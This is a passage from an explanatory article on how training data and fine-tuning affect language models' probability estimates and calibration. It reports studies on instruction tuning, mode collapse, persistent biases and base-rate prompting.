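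A developer could apply the same idea during training by weighting each document in inverse proportion to the reporting rate of its subject. But a model learns more than frequencies from documents, so giving very little weight to reports of house fires would also reduce what it learns about smoke alarms and escape routes.

### What later training does to probabilities

Fine-tuning and preference training can change a model's probabilities even when the training examples contain nothing about how common events are. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. They gave the models details about a respondent to an American survey, such as age and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured the probabilities of the answer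 letters, as Plečko and colleagues did in their main experiment.

Before tuning, the models mostly gave probabilities near 50%. Afterwards they often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%, even when the details they were given left the answer quite uncertain. Llama 3 70B went from being underconfident by 7 percentage points on average to being overconfident by 22.

Both errors could be mistaken for an effect of reporting bias. A model that pulls every probability towards 50% will overestimate rare events, as over-reporting would, while one that pushes unlikely answers towards zero will underestimate them. Cruz and colleagues didn't test this directly, because high incomes aren't rare, but anyone who compares answer probabilities for rare events needs to rule out both errors.

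Tuned models generally had lower calibration error when the researchers asked for a number. To calculate this error, the researchers grouped people by the model's estimated probability that they had a high income, then averaged the gap between that probability and the share who did. The error fell from 0.24 to 0.05 for GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.27 to 0.25 for the tuned Llama 3 70B. Results for untuned models were mixed.

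In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that a tuned model's choices can also differ from the probabilities it states. In one test, they asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose among five options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. It chose the first option essentially every time, so the 5% option had almost no chance of appearing.

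The comparison between stages of training uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the two match perfectly and 1 when they don't overlap. For OLMo 2, the average distance from the requested probabilities was 0.236 after pre-training, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Additional training alone doesn't seem to cause the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pre-training, mostly for coding, had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than the original's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540.

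GPT-4o described the requested probabilities accurately, but the prompt had stated them, so this is weak evidence of knowledge. A test on 100 questions from opinion surveys provides stronger evidence. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different people, the distance between its answers and the real results averaged 0.46. The distance fell to 0.22 when Jang and colleagues asked it directly for the percentages.

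A tuned model that favors the most likely continuation could write a hundred stories about parties without a single accident, yet give a reasonable estimate of how often accidents happen when asked. The same tendency can exaggerate a rare event if that event is the most likely continuation. If slightly more than half of the stories about mysterious charges end in fraud, a model that always picks the most likely ending will end every one in fraud.

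Preference training may encourage this loss of variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour responses that the untuned model already considers likely, even among equally correct ones. More preference data wouldn't remove that tendency. But the loss isn't inevitable, and some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

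Tuning also affects confidence in factual answers. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that the calibration error of Gemma 3 27B on a test of academic knowledge rose from 0.04 before tuning to 0.48 after. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. These figures describe how well a model judges whether its answer is right, which is different from judging how often an event such as a plane crash happens.

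Biases from pre-training can persist after fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They scored every version on 32 cognitive biases, including the availability heuristic. Versions with the same pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than versions with the same instruction data. This makes it less likely that ordinary fine-tuning would remove an effect of reporting bias. But the two models also differ in size and design, so the result doesn't show that the pre-training text caused the biases.

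### Corrections when asking the question

Users can't retrain a model, but they can put the base rate in the prompt. Suppose b is the base rate of a disease, h is the chance of a positive test in someone who has it, and f is the chance of a positive test in someone who doesn't. The probability that a person with a positive test has the disease is:

P(disease | positive) = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested models on problems of this kind. With h at 90% and f at 10%, the correct answer is 8.3% for a base rate of 1%, 50% for a base rate of 10%, and 79.4% for a base rate of 30%. Models in the later experiments came close to the correct answers when prompted to break the calculation into steps.

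Asking for several estimates was less successful, although people can sometimes improve a guess by making another and averaging the two. When Jhang asked for a weight with each estimate, the average error was 2.75 percentage points higher than when he asked for the estimates alone. Using those weights in the average, instead of counting the estimates equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights seems to have made the estimates themselves worse.

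General advice to be rational has also had modest effects. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told twelve older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to think of themselves as rational investors. Rational answers increased by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs. On three questions about risky choices, the researchers added a summary of prospect theory, including people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, and told the models to avoid such mistakes. This reduced rational answers by about 29%.

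Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with judgment tasks, which include using base rates. Models were 4.4% less accurate with prompts meant to reduce bias than with prompts meant to encourage it. Directly changing the models' activations reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% across the four families of tasks. But for judgment biases, this change lowered Qwen2.5's scores on other benchmarks by up to 19 percentage points.

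A specific figure is probably more useful to a model than a general warning that vivid events mislead people, because the warning doesn't indicate how large the correction should be. Retrieval can supply the figure, much as documents with disease statistics made ChatGPT-4 more accurate. But if a traveller asks about the risk of murder and the search returns recent headlines instead of crime statistics that include the murder rate, retrieval adds the reporting bias to the prompt.

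A user who never thinks of a danger won't supply a base rate for it or search for one. A broader question, such as what could go wrong with sixty guests in an old flat, might prompt a warning about the floor, much as the annotators mentioned absent objects once they were told to.
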